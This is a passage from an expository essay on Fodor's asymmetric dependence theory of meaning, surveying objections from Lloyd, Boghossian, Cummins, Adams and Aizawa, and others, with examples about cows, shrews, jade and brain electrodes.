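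The farmer may stop trusting the old look as soon as he or she reads that cows have changed, but it is the report that changes the farmer's response. A false report would have had the same effect, and if the change in cows had gone unreported, the look would still have caused COW. The present connection between the look and COW depends on the farmer's beliefs about cows, which can stay the same while the cows change.

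At breakfast, the farmer may already have a standing disposition to revise the association if it proves unreliable. But that disposition concerns what would happen after further experience, and it does not change the look's effect at breakfast.

A theory that made learning part of its account of meaning could use this evidence. Several routes would then be an advantage, because a learner who still recognises the cow's moo and smell can discover that it now looks different and learn to recognise it by its new look. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, reports that Fred Dretske combined multiple routes with learning in 1986. He contrasts this with Dan Lloyd's theory in *Simple Minds* (1989), which uses multiple routes but rejects the appeal to learning.

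### A theory built on several routes

Lloyd explains his idea with an imaginary device called Squint, which lives on a flat surface and has to move towards light to survive. Squint has two light sensors whose fields of view overlap. A central unit sends a signal to the motor only when both sensors fire. Each sensor occasionally misfires in the dark, independently of the other. If each misfired 1% of the time, they would misfire together only 0.01% of the time.

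In Aizawa's exposition, an inner event is a representation on Lloyd's theory if it meets three conditions:

- it depends on at least two events in different channels happening together;
- those events all depend on some single event, and the representation is of whichever such event is most probable, given that the representation occurs;
- it can cause another representation or some noticeable behaviour.

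Squint's signal therefore represents a light in the area where the two fields overlap. The theory selects the light rather than the state of a sensor because it requires content to be something that the routes share. Each sensor's state belongs only to its own channel, whereas the light affects both. Similarly, a cow's look and smell enter the body through different organs, but both come from the cow. Fodor's theory has no such requirement. It depends only on what would happen if connections broke, and a route can break near the cow or near the symbol.

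But Lloyd has to exclude rivals too. Two separate lights, one in each sensor's private area, would also make both sensors fire, though Lloyd argues that this is less probable than one light in the shared area. He also requires the represented event to be a natural one, not an arbitrary combination. Fertilisation, gestation and birth are parts of one natural event, reproduction, but a birth and a withdrawal of $10,000 from a bank are not. This requirement rules out arbitrary conjunctions in roughly the way that Fodor's ban rules out open disjunctions. Aizawa notes that it might have the odd consequence that nobody could represent cars or skyscrapers, since they are not natural kinds.

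Lloyd's device, Squint, needs both sensors, while a farmer can think of a cow after hearing a single moo. Lloyd requires that a representation occur only when its channels act together. Aizawa argues that he can't relax this requirement, because any event that depends on one cause also depends, statistically, on that cause combined with something irrelevant, so every event would have "multiple" channels. Lloyd's conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so the farmer's case doesn't refute them, but they don't explain how COW means cow when one route is enough. Aizawa concludes overall that the conditions are too weak and assign the wrong contents.

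### Boghossian's use of Fodor's premise

Boghossian thinks Fodor's reply about open disjunctions can be doubted, but accepts it provisionally to examine the rest of the theory. He takes the reply to restrict what symbols can mean. COW then means cow if cows are the distal cause on which all the other distal causes depend. Sensory patterns are no longer candidates for its meaning, so it doesn't matter that they would still cause COW without cows. The restriction also allows for the world W that Fodor's formulation requires, in which cows cause COW and nothing else does, because the patterns no longer count as something else.

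The restriction needs a definition of "distal" that doesn't already assume what COW means. "Outside the body" is too broad, because it also covers the light travelling from the cow to the eye, the moo travelling through the air and the molecules that carry the smell. If breeders changed how cows look and sound, the old kind of light and sound would still cause COW. Fodor would need a further reason to say that COW refers to the animal rather than to these intermediate causes.

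In his main argument, Boghossian grants the restriction and turns to the premise behind Fodor's reply. This premise, called the holism of belief fixation, is that what someone comes to believe in response to a stimulus depends on what else they believe. His example is a person who thinks "Lo, a magpie" on seeing a currawong, an Australian bird that can pass for a magpie. The person may believe that there are no currawongs in Australia, may have heard a currawong's call and think that magpies sound like that, or may trust the Pope, who has declared this currawong to be a magpie. Endlessly many other background beliefs could have the same effect. Fodor used the premise to show that almost any pattern can cause COW. Boghossian points out that, by the same reasoning, almost anything that isn't a cow can cause COW too.

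Boghossian argues that Fodor needs a world where cows alone cause COW. Suppose there were nearby worlds where cows and horses cause it, and others where cows and milk bottles do, but none where only cows do. These worlds would not single out the cow, because the dependence base could equally well be the compound "cow and horse, or cow and milk bottle". Fodor needs the cow-only world to exclude that compound.

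In that world, the thinker must have none of the beliefs that could lead from a horse, a milk bottle or a remark by the Pope to COW. A description of W must therefore rule out each belief in an endless list, which turns the open-ended disjunction in Fodor's reply into an open-ended conjunction. Since Fodor wants to explain meaning without semantic terms, the description cannot identify the beliefs by what they are about. Boghossian finds it "utterly incredible" that there could be such a description.

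One might try to shorten it by removing all the thinker's other beliefs at once, but by Fodor's own premise, background beliefs also help cows to cause COW. Cohen gives a related example against theories that appeal to ideal conditions for forming beliefs. Someone who believes aardvarks are too small to see will not think there is an aardvark in the room, even with one in full view. Some beliefs therefore have to be absent for the right animal to cause the symbol, and others may have to be present. In a world where the thinker had no other beliefs, the thinker might recognise very few cows, and that world would be far from the actual one.

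Boghossian adds that nobody could recognise a suitable description even if they found one. To check that a physical description excludes a belief, one has to know what having that belief physically requires. Fodor offers only sufficient conditions for meaning, which do not settle when a meaning is absent. Even if the theory also gave necessary conditions, there would be endlessly many beliefs to check. This part of the argument is weaker, since a theory can be true even if nobody can confirm it.

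Fodor's best answer is probably that he never undertook to describe W. His condition requires only that such a world exist and be near enough, just as PROTON needed only a connection with protons, however it came about. He can also keep his point about open disjunctions. A symbol's meaning has to be something a thinker can have in mind, and an endless list of patterns is a poor candidate. But a possible world can lack endlessly many beliefs without anyone having to think of them all.

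## A shrew taken for a mouse, and two minerals called jade

Fodor may not have to describe the world W, but he does need a fact about which connections would survive if another one failed. Robert Cummins doubts that any such fact supports the theory. In *Covariance II*, chapter 5 of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), he considers someone who regularly mistakes shrews for mice. A shrew is a small insect-eating mammal with a longer snout than a mouse. To this person it has the same "mousey" look, and the look causes MOUSE:

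mouse → mousey look → MOUSE

shrew → mousey look → MOUSE

On Fodor's theory, MOUSE means mouse and not mouse-or-shrew because the shrew's connection with the symbol depends asymmetrically on the mouse's. Cummins expresses this with two counterfactuals:

- If mice didn't cause MOUSE, shrews wouldn't cause it either.
- If shrews didn't cause MOUSE, mice wouldn't cause it either.

Fodor needs the first to be true and the second to be false.

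### Four ways to break the connections

Mice and shrews each produce a mousey look, which causes MOUSE. If the look stopped causing MOUSE, neither animal would cause MOUSE this way. But one animal might stop producing the look while the other still produced it. Cummins suggests that mice could catch a disfiguring disease, or that the person could learn how shrews differ from mice, after which shrews would no longer look like mice to them.

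| Connection that fails | Link that breaks | Effect on the other animal | Does Fodor need this result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse → MOUSE | look → MOUSE | shrews stop causing MOUSE | yes |
| mouse → MOUSE | mouse → look | shrews still cause MOUSE | no |
| shrew → MOUSE | look → MOUSE | mice stop causing MOUSE | no |
| shrew → MOUSE | shrew → look | mice still cause MOUSE | yes |

Always breaking the link between the look and the symbol makes each animal's connection to the symbol depend on the other's, while always breaking the link between the animal and the look leaves the two connections independent. Fodor gets his asymmetry only by breaking the look-to-symbol link for mice and the animal-to-look link for shrews. Someone who wanted MOUSE to mean shrew could swap the two and get an equally good asymmetry in favour of shrews.

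Suppose two lamps are plugged into one extension lead, and someone wants to prove that lamp B depends on lamp A but not the reverse. They turn off A by unplugging the lead, and B goes out too. Then they turn off B by unscrewing its bulb, and A stays lit. This doesn't prove that B depends on A, because unscrewing A's bulb would have left B lit as well.

The argument about the horse at dusk made the same switch. For cows, it broke the link near the symbol, and for horses, it broke the link near the animal.

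### Can nearness choose the link?

Fodor's possible-worlds formulation might seem to settle which link breaks, since we can ask which break requires the smaller departure from the actual world. Cummins considers this reply for shrews. Learning to tell shrews from mice is a modest change, whereas ceasing to respond to mousey looks at all is a drastic one. So in the nearest world where shrews don't cause MOUSE, mice still do.

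Cummins answers that this depends on what people are like. Learning about shrews might only make people unsure whenever they saw either animal, and then anything that stopped shrews from causing MOUSE would also stop mice from causing it. Even experts who could explain the difference well might do no better than chance at applying it, and Cummins compares them to doctors diagnosing diseases.

Most people probably could learn to recognise a shrew, so this answer has limited force. But applying the same standard to mice creates a problem. If losing the response to mousey looks is such a drastic change, then the nearest world where mice don't cause MOUSE should also be one where people keep that response and mice look different. In that world shrews still cause MOUSE, which Fodor has to avoid.

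A defender could say that changing every mouse is a bigger departure than changing one person's brain. That may be right, but a small change to the brain could also let the person tell the animals apart and keep MOUSE for the long-snouted shrews, withholding it from the mice. This seems less likely than keeping it for mice, but Fodor can't use the obvious reason, which is that MOUSE already means mouse.

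### How much the objection proves

Cummins admits that he has no "knock-down rebuttal" to someone who accepts the two rules and writes them into the definition. He still objects that the definition would then explain nothing. A symbol might mean mouse exactly when this odd pair of counterfactuals holds, but it is hard to believe that it means mouse because of them.

Fodor's best general defence is his view that laws are more basic than counterfactuals. Cohen notes that Fodor sometimes treats asymmetric dependence as metaphysically basic, so it needs no further analysis. Counterfactuals would then be only rough evidence of which law depends on which, and there would be no reason to expect one rule to fit them all. But as Cohen says, this makes alleged counterexamples even harder to assess. It also weakens the case for the theory, because the examples that made it attractive relied on claims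 about what would happen if cows or horses stopped causing COW. An opponent who thinks that MOUSE means the mousey look could also claim that the basic dependence runs the other way.

A more specific defence adds a second way for mice to cause MOUSE. Cummins's diagram includes only one, the look that mice share with shrews. Suppose that mice can also cause MOUSE by a squeak that shrews don't make, and that only the brain's responses can change. If shrews stop causing MOUSE because the look has lost its effect, mice still cause it by squeaking. If mice stop causing it, the look and the squeak must both have lost their effect, so shrews stop too. The same rule about what can change now gives both of the answers Fodor needs.

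The same restriction made each sensory pattern depend on the cow when there were several routes, and with it Fodor would again lose his explanation of SMOKE. It also works only if mice have a route to the symbol that shrews don't share.

### The look as a rival to the mouse

If the mousey look is the only route to MOUSE, Fodor's solution for shrews makes the stopping problem worse. When mice stop causing MOUSE, shrews stop too only if the mousey look has lost its effect. So strictly, the shrew's connection to MOUSE depends on the look's connection, and the mouse's connection fails for the same reason. The argument that MOUSE doesn't mean shrew therefore supports "mousey look" as its meaning at least as well as "mouse".

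Comparing the mouse directly with the look doesn't help, because the theory then makes the look the content, just as it made the pattern the content for the single-route cow. Fodor can avoid this result only by disallowing any change in how mice look.

He can't easily disallow this change, because he needed the corresponding one for shrews. The second counterfactual was false only because shrews stopped looking mousey while the look kept its effect. He would have to allow shrews to lose the look but not allow mice to lose it. Saying that the change for shrews happens in the person, through learning, doesn't help, since a person could also change so that mice no longer looked mousey to them.

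### Broomhilda's training

Cummins also suspects that Fodor has the order of explanation backwards. Perhaps a MOUSE caused by a shrew is an error simply because MOUSE means mouse, and would be an error even if the mouse and shrew connections depended on each other. He illustrates this with a story about a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion.

Only a mouse will work in the potion, but mice are so rare that perhaps nobody has seen one for generations. The tribe teaches all its children how to catch mice, and a girl called Broomhilda learns by practising on shrews. She has never seen a mouse and wouldn't recognise one. She knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't, but only the medicine woman knows how to make it. S is the symbol that Broomhilda acquires.

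Shrews cause Broomhilda to think S only because of the connection between S and mice, since the purpose of her training is to catch a mouse. But mice would cause S only because shrews do, since she learned from shrews. Neither connection is more fundamental, so Cummins concludes that on Fodor's theory S should mean shrew-or-mouse. He thinks S plainly means mouse, and that Broomhilda is wrong whenever a shrew makes her think S.

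Fodor answers with the synchronic clause, which counts only Broomhilda's present dispositions. Both of these dependencies concern how she came to have S, so the clause excludes them. Cummins finds this "rather ad hoc", which is a little unfair, because Fodor needed the clause anyway to deal with the salivating dog. But excluding her history doesn't show that S means mouse, because mice and shrews look the same to her and she would currently respond to both in the same way.

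The potion gives Fodor another difference between mice and shrews. If the medicine woman reported that an animal had failed in the potion, Broomhilda would presumably stop thinking of it as S. If the potion worked, the report could make her think S even if she had never seen the animal. Mice could then cause S in a way that shrews could not. This would depend on inference, but Fodor allowed that for PROTON.

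Cummins anticipates the objection that S is then not a primitive symbol, because it abbreviates something like "animal that works in the potion". He replies that one could invent a similar story for a symbol as simple as PUCE, which stands for a brownish purple, but he doesn't give the story.

### Which kind keeps the symbol?

Fodor offered a non-semantic reason why a symbol would keep applying to the right kind of thing once people could tell it from a lookalike. His example was XYZ, a liquid from a thought experiment by Putnam. People would ordinarily take XYZ for water, but it is chemically quite different from H2O, and chemists could distinguish the two.

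In the argument Boghossian quotes, Fodor compares two changes. For WATER to respond to H2O and not XYZ, people need only become able to tell the liquids apart, because they are already disposed to apply the symbol only to things of the same kind as their local samples, which are H2O. For WATER to respond to XYZ and not H2O, people would have to gain this ability and also lose the disposition. The H2O-only world requires fewer changes, so it is nearer.

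Boghossian objects that changes can't simply be counted, because some are much bigger than others. Suppose that a tiny change to the tissue in people's nostrils would make XYZ smell foul, but that a great deal would have to change before H2O stopped being easy to confuse with other substances. A world where people apply WATER only to XYZ might then need a small physical change and a small change of intention, while a world where they apply it only to H2O might need a huge physical change. In purely physical terms, the XYZ-only world could be nearer. Fodor could give extra weight to the change of intention, but that would bring intentional facts into the account of distance.

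Fodor replied that worlds should be compared in pairs, with other things equal. In both worlds of the pair, people have the altered noses. In the first, they keep their old disposition and withhold WATER from the foul-smelling liquid, while in the second they reserve WATER for that liquid. The second world differs from the actual world in every way that the first does, and also in the disposition. This answers the example of the noses well, but the answer depends entirely on the disposition.

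Fodor described that disposition as an intention to use "water" for a kind of thing, though he added that his account didn't have to mention that it was an intention. If the disposition is an intention, it already has content, so a creature with only one contentful state, which Fodor thought possible, couldn't have it. The argument also picks out the wrong animal in Broomhilda's case, because all her samples are shrews.

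### Jadeite and nephrite

In principle, a person can learn to distinguish shrews from mice and XYZ from H2O. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa discussed a harder case in 1994 and again in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but at one time nobody could distinguish them chemically, and people took both for jade.

At that time, JADE meant neither jadeite nor nephrite, because each mineral's causal link to JADE depended on the other's. It was a law that jadeite caused JADE, but if jadeite had stopped causing it, nephrite would immediately have stopped too, since anything that made people unresponsive to one would have made them unresponsive to the other. By the same reasoning, if nephrite had stopped causing JADE, jadeite would have stopped too, so the dependence was symmetric.

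The natural answer is that JADE meant jade, which includes both jadeite and nephrite. The Encyclopedia argues that Fodor's condition rules this out as well. If jade stopped causing JADE, jadeite and nephrite would stop causing it, but if either mineral stopped, jade would stop too. Because the dependence runs both ways, the theory gives JADE no meaning. In Broomhilda's case, Cummins thought that mutual dependence would make the symbol mean the disjunction, so Fodor's critics don't agree about what the theory implies when dependence is mutual.

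The disagreement depends partly on how one reads the condition. In the Encyclopedia's wording, it covers all causes "that are not Xs". Pieces of jadeite are pieces of jade, so one could say that the condition does not apply to them when X is jade. On this reading, JADE could mean jade, but the disjunction problem would return. Cows and horses are both cows-or-horses, so COW would satisfy the condition for cow-or-horse as well as for cow. Cohen's formulation avoids this by covering every property other than the one the symbol expresses. Being jadeite is a different property from being jade, so the Encyclopedia's result still follows.

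As with shrews, the result also depends on which link is broken. If either jadeite or nephrite turned bright blue, the other would still cause JADE. Neither connection would then depend on the other, which is how Fodor explained symbols with a truly disjunctive meaning. So if the link between the mineral and its look fails, JADE can mean jadeite-or-nephrite, but if the link between the look and the symbol fails, JADE means nothing. No choice of link that treats the two minerals alike can make JADE mean only one of them.

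### A liquid that nobody could tell from water

Fodor might say that the problem with jade was temporary, since chemists eventually learned to distinguish the two minerals. Boghossian therefore imagines a liquid, ABC, that differs from H2O only in gravitational fields as strong as those inside black holes, where no human could survive long enough to measure anything. ABC is plentiful on Pluto, and anyone who found it would think WATER.

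Boghossian relies on an account of natural kinds from Saul Kripke and Putnam. On this account, the word "water" works as if someone had pointed at the local samples and named whatever kind all or most of them belong to. That kind is H2O, so ABC isn't water, even if nobody could ever find this out. But humans can't reach any situation in which H2O causes WATER and ABC wouldn't. If meaning depends only on what would cause the symbol in situations humans can reach, WATER means H2O-or-ABC.

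Boghossian calls this consequence verificationist, because it makes the ability to think about one kind and not another depend on the ability to tell them apart. Fodor agreed that theories based on laws and counterfactuals tend toward verificationism. To avoid it, he required in the 1990 version that the thing a symbol means must actually have caused some occurrences of the symbol. H2O has caused WATER many times, but ABC never has, because it is on Pluto. WATER therefore can't mean ABC, even though counterfactuals alone don't rule that out.

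The requirement implies that no primitive symbol can stand for something that has never existed, and Boghossian sees no argument for that restriction. Without the requirement, Fodor could say that UNICORN means unicorn because unicorns would cause the symbol if there were any. UNICORN is perhaps a poor test, since it might be built from HORSE and HORN. A symbol for a substance proposed by a failed scientific theory would be harder to break down into simpler symbols.

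The requirement also creates a new problem with Broomhilda. No mouse has ever caused S in her, so S can't mean mouse on the 1990 version. In Cohen's statement of that version, the dependence condition applies only to other things that actually cause the symbol, so mice don't prevent S from meaning shrew.

Boghossian's main objection is that the remedy works only if the lookalike is absent from the local environment. Suppose lakes, rivers and the atmosphere contain traces of ABC, which occasionally cause WATER. ABC then meets the requirement, and the dependence between the two liquids is as symmetric as before. Yet on the Kripke–Putnam account, "water" still refers only to H2O, since most of the local samples are H2O. Boghossian compares the ABC to iron pyrites, or fool's gold, which doesn't count as gold just because some got mixed in with the samples.

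Fodor conceded that his revised theory was still slightly verificationist. He thought this harmless, because the theory now required people to be able to distinguish a thing only from the symbol's other actual causes. He responded similarly to Lynne Rudder Baker's example of someone who learns CAT entirely from robot cats and then meets a real one. He accepted that this person's CAT applies to both robots and cats.

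That is defensible for ABC. An assayer can show a prospector that a lump of pyrites isn't gold, but nobody could correct a person who took ABC for water, so it is less obvious that the person has made a mistake. It is harder to accept that the amount of ABC makes no difference. Some occurrences are enough to meet the requirement, so a single drop of ABC would change the meaning of WATER as much as an ocean of it.

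In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor dropped the requirement, arguing that the laws of nature don't permit such lookalikes. Boghossian had already argued that physics gives no reason to think so. The two molecules would have to behave identically only in the places that humans can reach, and physicists don't classify molecules by where humans can survive.

Adams and Aizawa (1992) argued in *“X” means X* that the 1990 conditions as a whole are both too strong and too weak. The requirement of an actual cause seems both too strong and too weak even on its own, since it denies meaning to symbols for things that don't exist and admits any lookalike that has caused the symbol once.

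Other pairs would occur together under any laws of nature. W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is present, and who has to decide whether it means rabbit or undetached rabbit part. Cohen applies this problem to the symbol AARDVARK. Aardvarks and undetached aardvark parts are always present together, so neither causes AARDVARK without the other in any possible world. The symbol's actual history doesn't distinguish them either, because every aardvark that caused it had its parts. In 1994 Fodor responded by also appealing to the inferences that a thinker draws with the symbol, so dependence among laws no longer had to settle the question by itself.

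### Is the shared appearance the only candidate left?

When two kinds tie because they look the same, their shared look is an obvious candidate for the dependence base. If people recognise jade only by sight, the look is the base, as the pattern was for the cow recognised by a single route. The requirement of an actual cause doesn't exclude the look, because it has caused tokens of JADE for as long as the minerals have.

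"The look" could mean the pattern on the retina or the green, waxy surface of the stone, and this matters for the stopping problem. Boghossian was prepared to grant Fodor that only distal causes are candidates for meaning. That excludes the retinal pattern but not the surface, which is as far from the observer as the stone is:

jadeite → green, waxy surface → retinal pattern → JADE

The surface is nearer to the symbol than the mineral is, so JADE would mean a kind of surface. That content is distal but wrong, because someone who took polished glass for jade would not be mistaken. For the same reason, GOLD would be true of pyrites.

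The surface is a weaker candidate for the content if people also recognise jade by its weight or by the sound it makes when struck. No single appearance is then the dependence base, and if only the brain's responses can change, each appearance depends asymmetrically on each mineral, as each sensory pattern did on the cow. These additional routes can rule out the look as the content, but they leave jadeite and nephrite tied, because the two minerals share all these appearances.

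On the Kripke–Putnam account, the meaning is the kind to which most of the local samples belong, which is a better candidate than any appearance. WATER therefore means H2O even if the lakes contain traces of ABC. Jade samples divide into two well-defined kinds, and Boghossian thinks it tempting to say that the word applies to both. If the samples had nothing in common beneath the surface, the word would refer to nothing. These are the verdicts most people would want, but they depend on what proportion of the samples belongs to each kind and on a disposition to treat the samples as a kind.

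Fodor could try to take the proportions into account by requiring that the thing a symbol means has caused most of its occurrences, or at least more of them than any rival has. This would exclude the traces of ABC. But the clear, colourless appearance of water is present whenever someone sees either H2O or ABC and thinks WATER, so it would count as causing more occurrences than either liquid.

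## An electrode that produces the cow symbol

Horses, shrews and traces of ABC all cause a symbol through the senses because they look like something else, but other causes bypass the senses. If COW is the firing of certain neurons, a surgeon could produce it by stimulating them with an electrode, even in a dark, silent room with no cow nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions other causes of this kind, including LSD, a brain tumour and random quantum events in the neurons.

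COW should also mean cow when an electrode produces it. If the current makes a patient think of something, the patient thinks of a cow rather than the current. Robustness requires the same answer.

### The condition that fails

Fodor's first condition still holds with the electrode in place, because it is still a law that cows cause COW. The second condition, which requires every other actual cause of COW to depend asymmetrically on cows' causing it, fails. Suppose cows came to look, sound and smell different, or the patient's brain stopped responding to how they look, sound and smell now. Either change would stop cows from causing COW, but the current would still make the neurons fire.

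In the single-route case, cows caused COW only through the retinal pattern, so the pattern was a rival candidate for the meaning. Here, cows would still cause COW if the electrode's battery ran out, so COW doesn't mean the electrode. But the electrode causes COW independently of cows, and one independent cause is enough to stop cows from being the dependence base.

Electrodes are less of a problem for other causal theories. A theory that appeals to normal conditions can exclude them because people don't normally have electrodes in their heads. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) covers only symbols for natural kinds. On this theory, a symbol refers to the kind that causes it most efficiently, meaning in the largest share of the person's actual encounters with that kind. In the Encyclopedia's example, one kind causes a symbol in four out of six encounters and another in three out of three.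 The symbol refers to the second kind, although the first has caused it more often.

Rupert's theory counts encounters, and an electrode that nobody has inserted has none. One that a surgeon has inserted might produce COW every time, but the theory excludes it because electrodes are not a natural kind. LSD probably is a natural kind, so the theory has to rely on the drug's effects being too diffuse to trigger any one symbol often enough. Because Rupert makes the causes of a symbol compete, LSD would have to do better than cows at producing COW to be a counterexample, whereas under Fodor's second condition it would only have to produce COW without them.

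Rupert's theory has more trouble ruling out sensory patterns as the content of COW. Whenever a cow causes COW, a sensory pattern from the cow does too, so cows can't be more efficient than the patterns at causing COW. The Encyclopedia suggests that the patterns are not natural kinds, and that this may be the only way to exclude them.

### Moving the electrode along the chain

An electrode can also act further from COW. Take the longer version of the chain:

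cow → retinal pattern → optic nerve → visual cortex → COW

A current on the retina that imitated the pattern from a cow would work much as a film of a cow does. It would still need every later link in the causal chain from the retina to the symbol. The further inward the electrode is placed, the fewer links it needs, and the fewer candidates for the meaning of COW meet the second condition.

| Where the current acts | Links it still needs | Candidates that fail because of it |
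|---|---|---|
| Retina | retina → nerve, nerve → cortex, cortex → COW | cow |
| Optic nerve | nerve → cortex, cortex → COW | cow, retinal pattern |
| Visual cortex | cortex → COW | cow, retinal pattern, nerve activity |
| The neurons of COW itself | none | all four earlier causes |

For example, if the retina stopped stimulating the optic nerve, the retinal pattern would no longer cause COW, but a current in the nerve still would. So the nerve current's effect on COW doesn't depend on the retinal pattern's effect, and the pattern can't be the dependence base. A current applied directly to COW is the most proximal cause, because no break in the causal chain from the cow would stop it from producing the symbol.

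The single-route chain favoured a sensory pattern over the cow as the meaning of COW, but both fail once the electrode is added, so the electrode is not evidence for the pattern. A change in voltage across the neurons' membranes might still qualify, since both the electrode's current and signals from the visual cortex make the neurons fire by producing it. If that change counts as a cause of COW rather than part of it, every other cause depends on it. But it causes every occurrence of COW, so Fodor's strict reading of robustness excludes it, and the theory gives COW no meaning.

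Fodor can accept this without contradiction because his conditions are only sufficient. But if somebody can artificially stimulate nearly any group of neurons, then, as the Encyclopedia argues, symbols will rarely or never satisfy the second condition, and the theory will apply to few, if any, of the symbols cognitive scientists study.

### Adams, Aizawa and Warfield

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa developed this kind of objection in a series of papers. In the first, published in 1992, they argued that Fodor's conditions fail as stated. The electrode illustrates how the conditions can be too strong, since COW means cow but doesn't meet them. Adams and Aizawa also suggested possible ways to repair the theory.

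Other philosophers asked how the objection was related to Ned Block's, about a world where trees cause the string "cow". In *Fodorian Semantics, Pathologies, and "Block's Problem"*, Adams and Aizawa (1993) replied that Block's problem doesn't threaten Fodor's theory, but that their own, the Pathologies Problem, does. The electrode might be harder for Fodor because it already causes COW, so only the connection between cows and COW has to break, whereas Block's world needed two changes.

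Ted Warfield defended Fodor in 1994 by proposing a different reading of one of the existing conditions and adding a new one. Adams and Aizawa replied in *"X" means X: Fodor/Warfield Semantics* (1994) that they had suggested the same moves themselves, and that neither saves the theory from the original objection.

The electrode problem is hard to solve by stressing the word "actually" in the second condition. In the Encyclopedia's wording, that condition covers only things that actually cause COW. Hardly anyone has an electrode next to the relevant neurons, so the mere fact that a current would cause COW might be harmless. But COW would stop meeting the condition as soon as a surgeon switched the current on, although nothing about the patient's grasp of cows had changed. The condition also fails without a surgeon if a random event in a neuron ever sets off COW.

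Voltolini (1998) makes a related complaint in *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning*. He argues that in some cases the pattern of dependence implies that a symbol's meaning has changed, although robustness requires the meaning to stay the same.

Another change would add a condition that excludes non-psychological causes. This would fit the case, since Adams and Aizawa called the electrode and the drug "non-psychological interventions". But it is difficult to define "psychological" without mentioning content. One could require a psychological cause to act through the sense organs. That would exclude the surgeon's current, but it would also exclude the thought about milk that brings cows to mind, and Fodor wants his theory to explain why that thought doesn't affect what COW means.

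A rule that excluded electrodes would also exclude too much of perception. A cochlear implant is an electrode in the inner ear that lets deaf people hear. If its user hears a moo and thinks of a cow, that is an ordinary case of recognising a cow. The implant and the surgeon's electrode both stimulate nerve cells with a current. Using the implant counts as hearing because a microphone connects it to sounds in the environment, so a rule that admitted it and excluded the surgeon's electrode would have to depend on what causes the current. Fodor would then need to say which connections to the environment matter, and he hoped the dependencies would settle that.

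Fodor's best defence is probably that the electrode's effect belongs to neurophysiology rather than psychology. Barry Loewer and Georges Rey, in a passage that Rønning quotes, describe Fodor's physicalism as non-reductive. Psychology can put two events in the same category even if they differ neurophysiologically. COW may be the firing of one group of neurons in one farmer and of a different group in the neighbour. If so, there is no general law that a current in a certain place causes COW. The electrode's effect on this farmer depends on how the farmer's brain implements the symbol, while Fodor's condition concerns psychological laws.

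This would exclude electrodes, and perhaps also some sensory patterns, since the patterns that cause COW differ from person to person. But some errors are peculiar to one person. Suppose one farmer regularly mistakes a particular tree stump for a cow and nobody else does. The theory has to explain why COW doesn't mean cow-or-stump in this farmer, so the second condition has to apply to the stump. If it applies to every cause peculiar to one person, it applies to the electrode too.

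### Why would the other causes depend on cows?

The electrode example raises the question of why any cause of COW should depend on cows. Neurons respond to chemicals and voltages, which many things can supply. The Encyclopedia asks why foxes should be able to cause a neurochemical event in people only because dogs can, and the same question arises for horses and cows.

The natural way to explain the dependencies relies on what the symbols mean. COW means cow, HORSE means horse, and people associate horses with cows, so someone who didn't connect COW with cows would have no reason to think COW on seeing a horse. But Fodor wanted to use the dependencies to explain what the symbols mean. According to the Encyclopedia, William Seager (1993), Charles Wallis (1995), Martha Gibson (1996), and Adams and Aizawa all made this kind of objection.

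A definition of naturalism from Loewer's *A guide to naturalizing semantics* (1997), quoted by Rønning, helps make the circularity charge precise. On this definition, God needed only to create "the naturalistic entities and laws" to create our world, and everything else follows from them. Suppose God has made the cows, the horses, the light and the neurons, with all their physical connections, but hasn't separately decided what any symbol means. The circularity charge then becomes the question of whether the right dependencies already exist.

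There is some dependence in the case of the horse at dusk, because horses and cows cause the symbol through the same retinal pattern. But as with mice and shrews, the shared pattern only means that both animals would stop causing the symbol together, which doesn't establish which connection depends on the other.

The thought about milk is more troublesome. Suppose that years of association have connected the neurons of MILK to those of COW, so that when MILK fires, COW tends to fire too. This connection would remain if cows came to look, sound and smell different, or if the brain stopped responding to the old look, sound and smell. The neurons of MILK would then work like a built-in electrode, and their effect on COW would not depend on cows.

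The claim that thoughts of milk cause COW only because cows do probably seemed obvious because it is natural to imagine that COW has stopped meaning cow, in which case milk would have no reason to bring it to mind. In *A Theory of Reference*, Putnam interprets Fodor this way, taking him to think that if cats didn't cause the word "cat", this would most likely be because the word didn't refer to cats. This reading makes the dependence plausible, but it relies on reference to do so.

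This difficulty affects sensory patterns as well as cows. The argument that a single pattern could meet even Fodor's longer list of conditions relied on his view that thoughts of milk depend on cows. If MILK can set off COW by itself, the pattern fails the second condition, for the same reason it fails when an electrode produces COW. The circularity charge therefore removes the cases for both proximal and distal content, at least when one thought can excite another directly.

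### Does it matter how the condition is met?

Fodor answers worries of this sort as he did for PROTON, by saying that the conditions only have to hold, however they are met. In the longer passage of 1987 that *Covariance II* quotes, he admits that the mechanisms linking protons to PROTON typically work by inference, and that they succeed because the inferences are sound. But he thinks these facts are "only contingently conditions for their success", so PROTON would still mean proton if some other mechanism had produced the same connection.

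Scientists often accept laws without knowing the mechanisms behind them. Rønning's example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Psychologists who don't know which neural mechanism is responsible can still treat it as a law that people see the lines this way. Fodor could similarly hold that horses' causing COW depends on cows' causing it, and leave the explanation to neuroscientists.

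This is a good answer to anyone who complains only that the mechanism is unknown, but the critics suspect that the dependencies exist because COW means cow. That is the most natural explanation, and if it is right, God would have had to settle the meaning before the dependencies could exist. The illusion doesn't raise the same problem, because nobody expects its explanation to begin with the fact that the lines look unequal.

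A defender could reduce the problem by giving asymmetric dependence a smaller role. Fodor uses it to explain both what gives a symbol its meaning and why other causes don't change that meaning. Suppose that something else, such as a history of learning, made COW mean cow. It would then be harmless to say that horses cause COW because COW means cow, and the resulting dependence could still help to explain why those occurrences are errors. But the history of learning would have to explain why COW means cow rather than the sensory pattern, and asymmetric dependence would no longer help to solve the stopping problem.

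Fodor also faces the opposite danger. If dependencies of the right form can exist without any help from meaning, they may exist where there is no meaning. Voltolini argues that such cases exist, so asymmetric dependence is not enough to give an expression a meaning. Fodor uses a strict robustness condition and a ban on diachronic dependence to exclude some of these cases. To exclude them all, he needs dependencies that occur only where there is meaning but don't exist because of it.

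### Cummins on inference and representation

Cummins raises the circularity charge at an earlier point, by asking how cows cause COW in the first place rather than why the horse-COW connection depends on the cow-COW connection. According to the computational theory of mind, which Fodor accepts, cows cause COW through inference. The system combines sensory information with what it has stored about cows and concludes that there is a cow. Both the sensory information and the stored information are representations.

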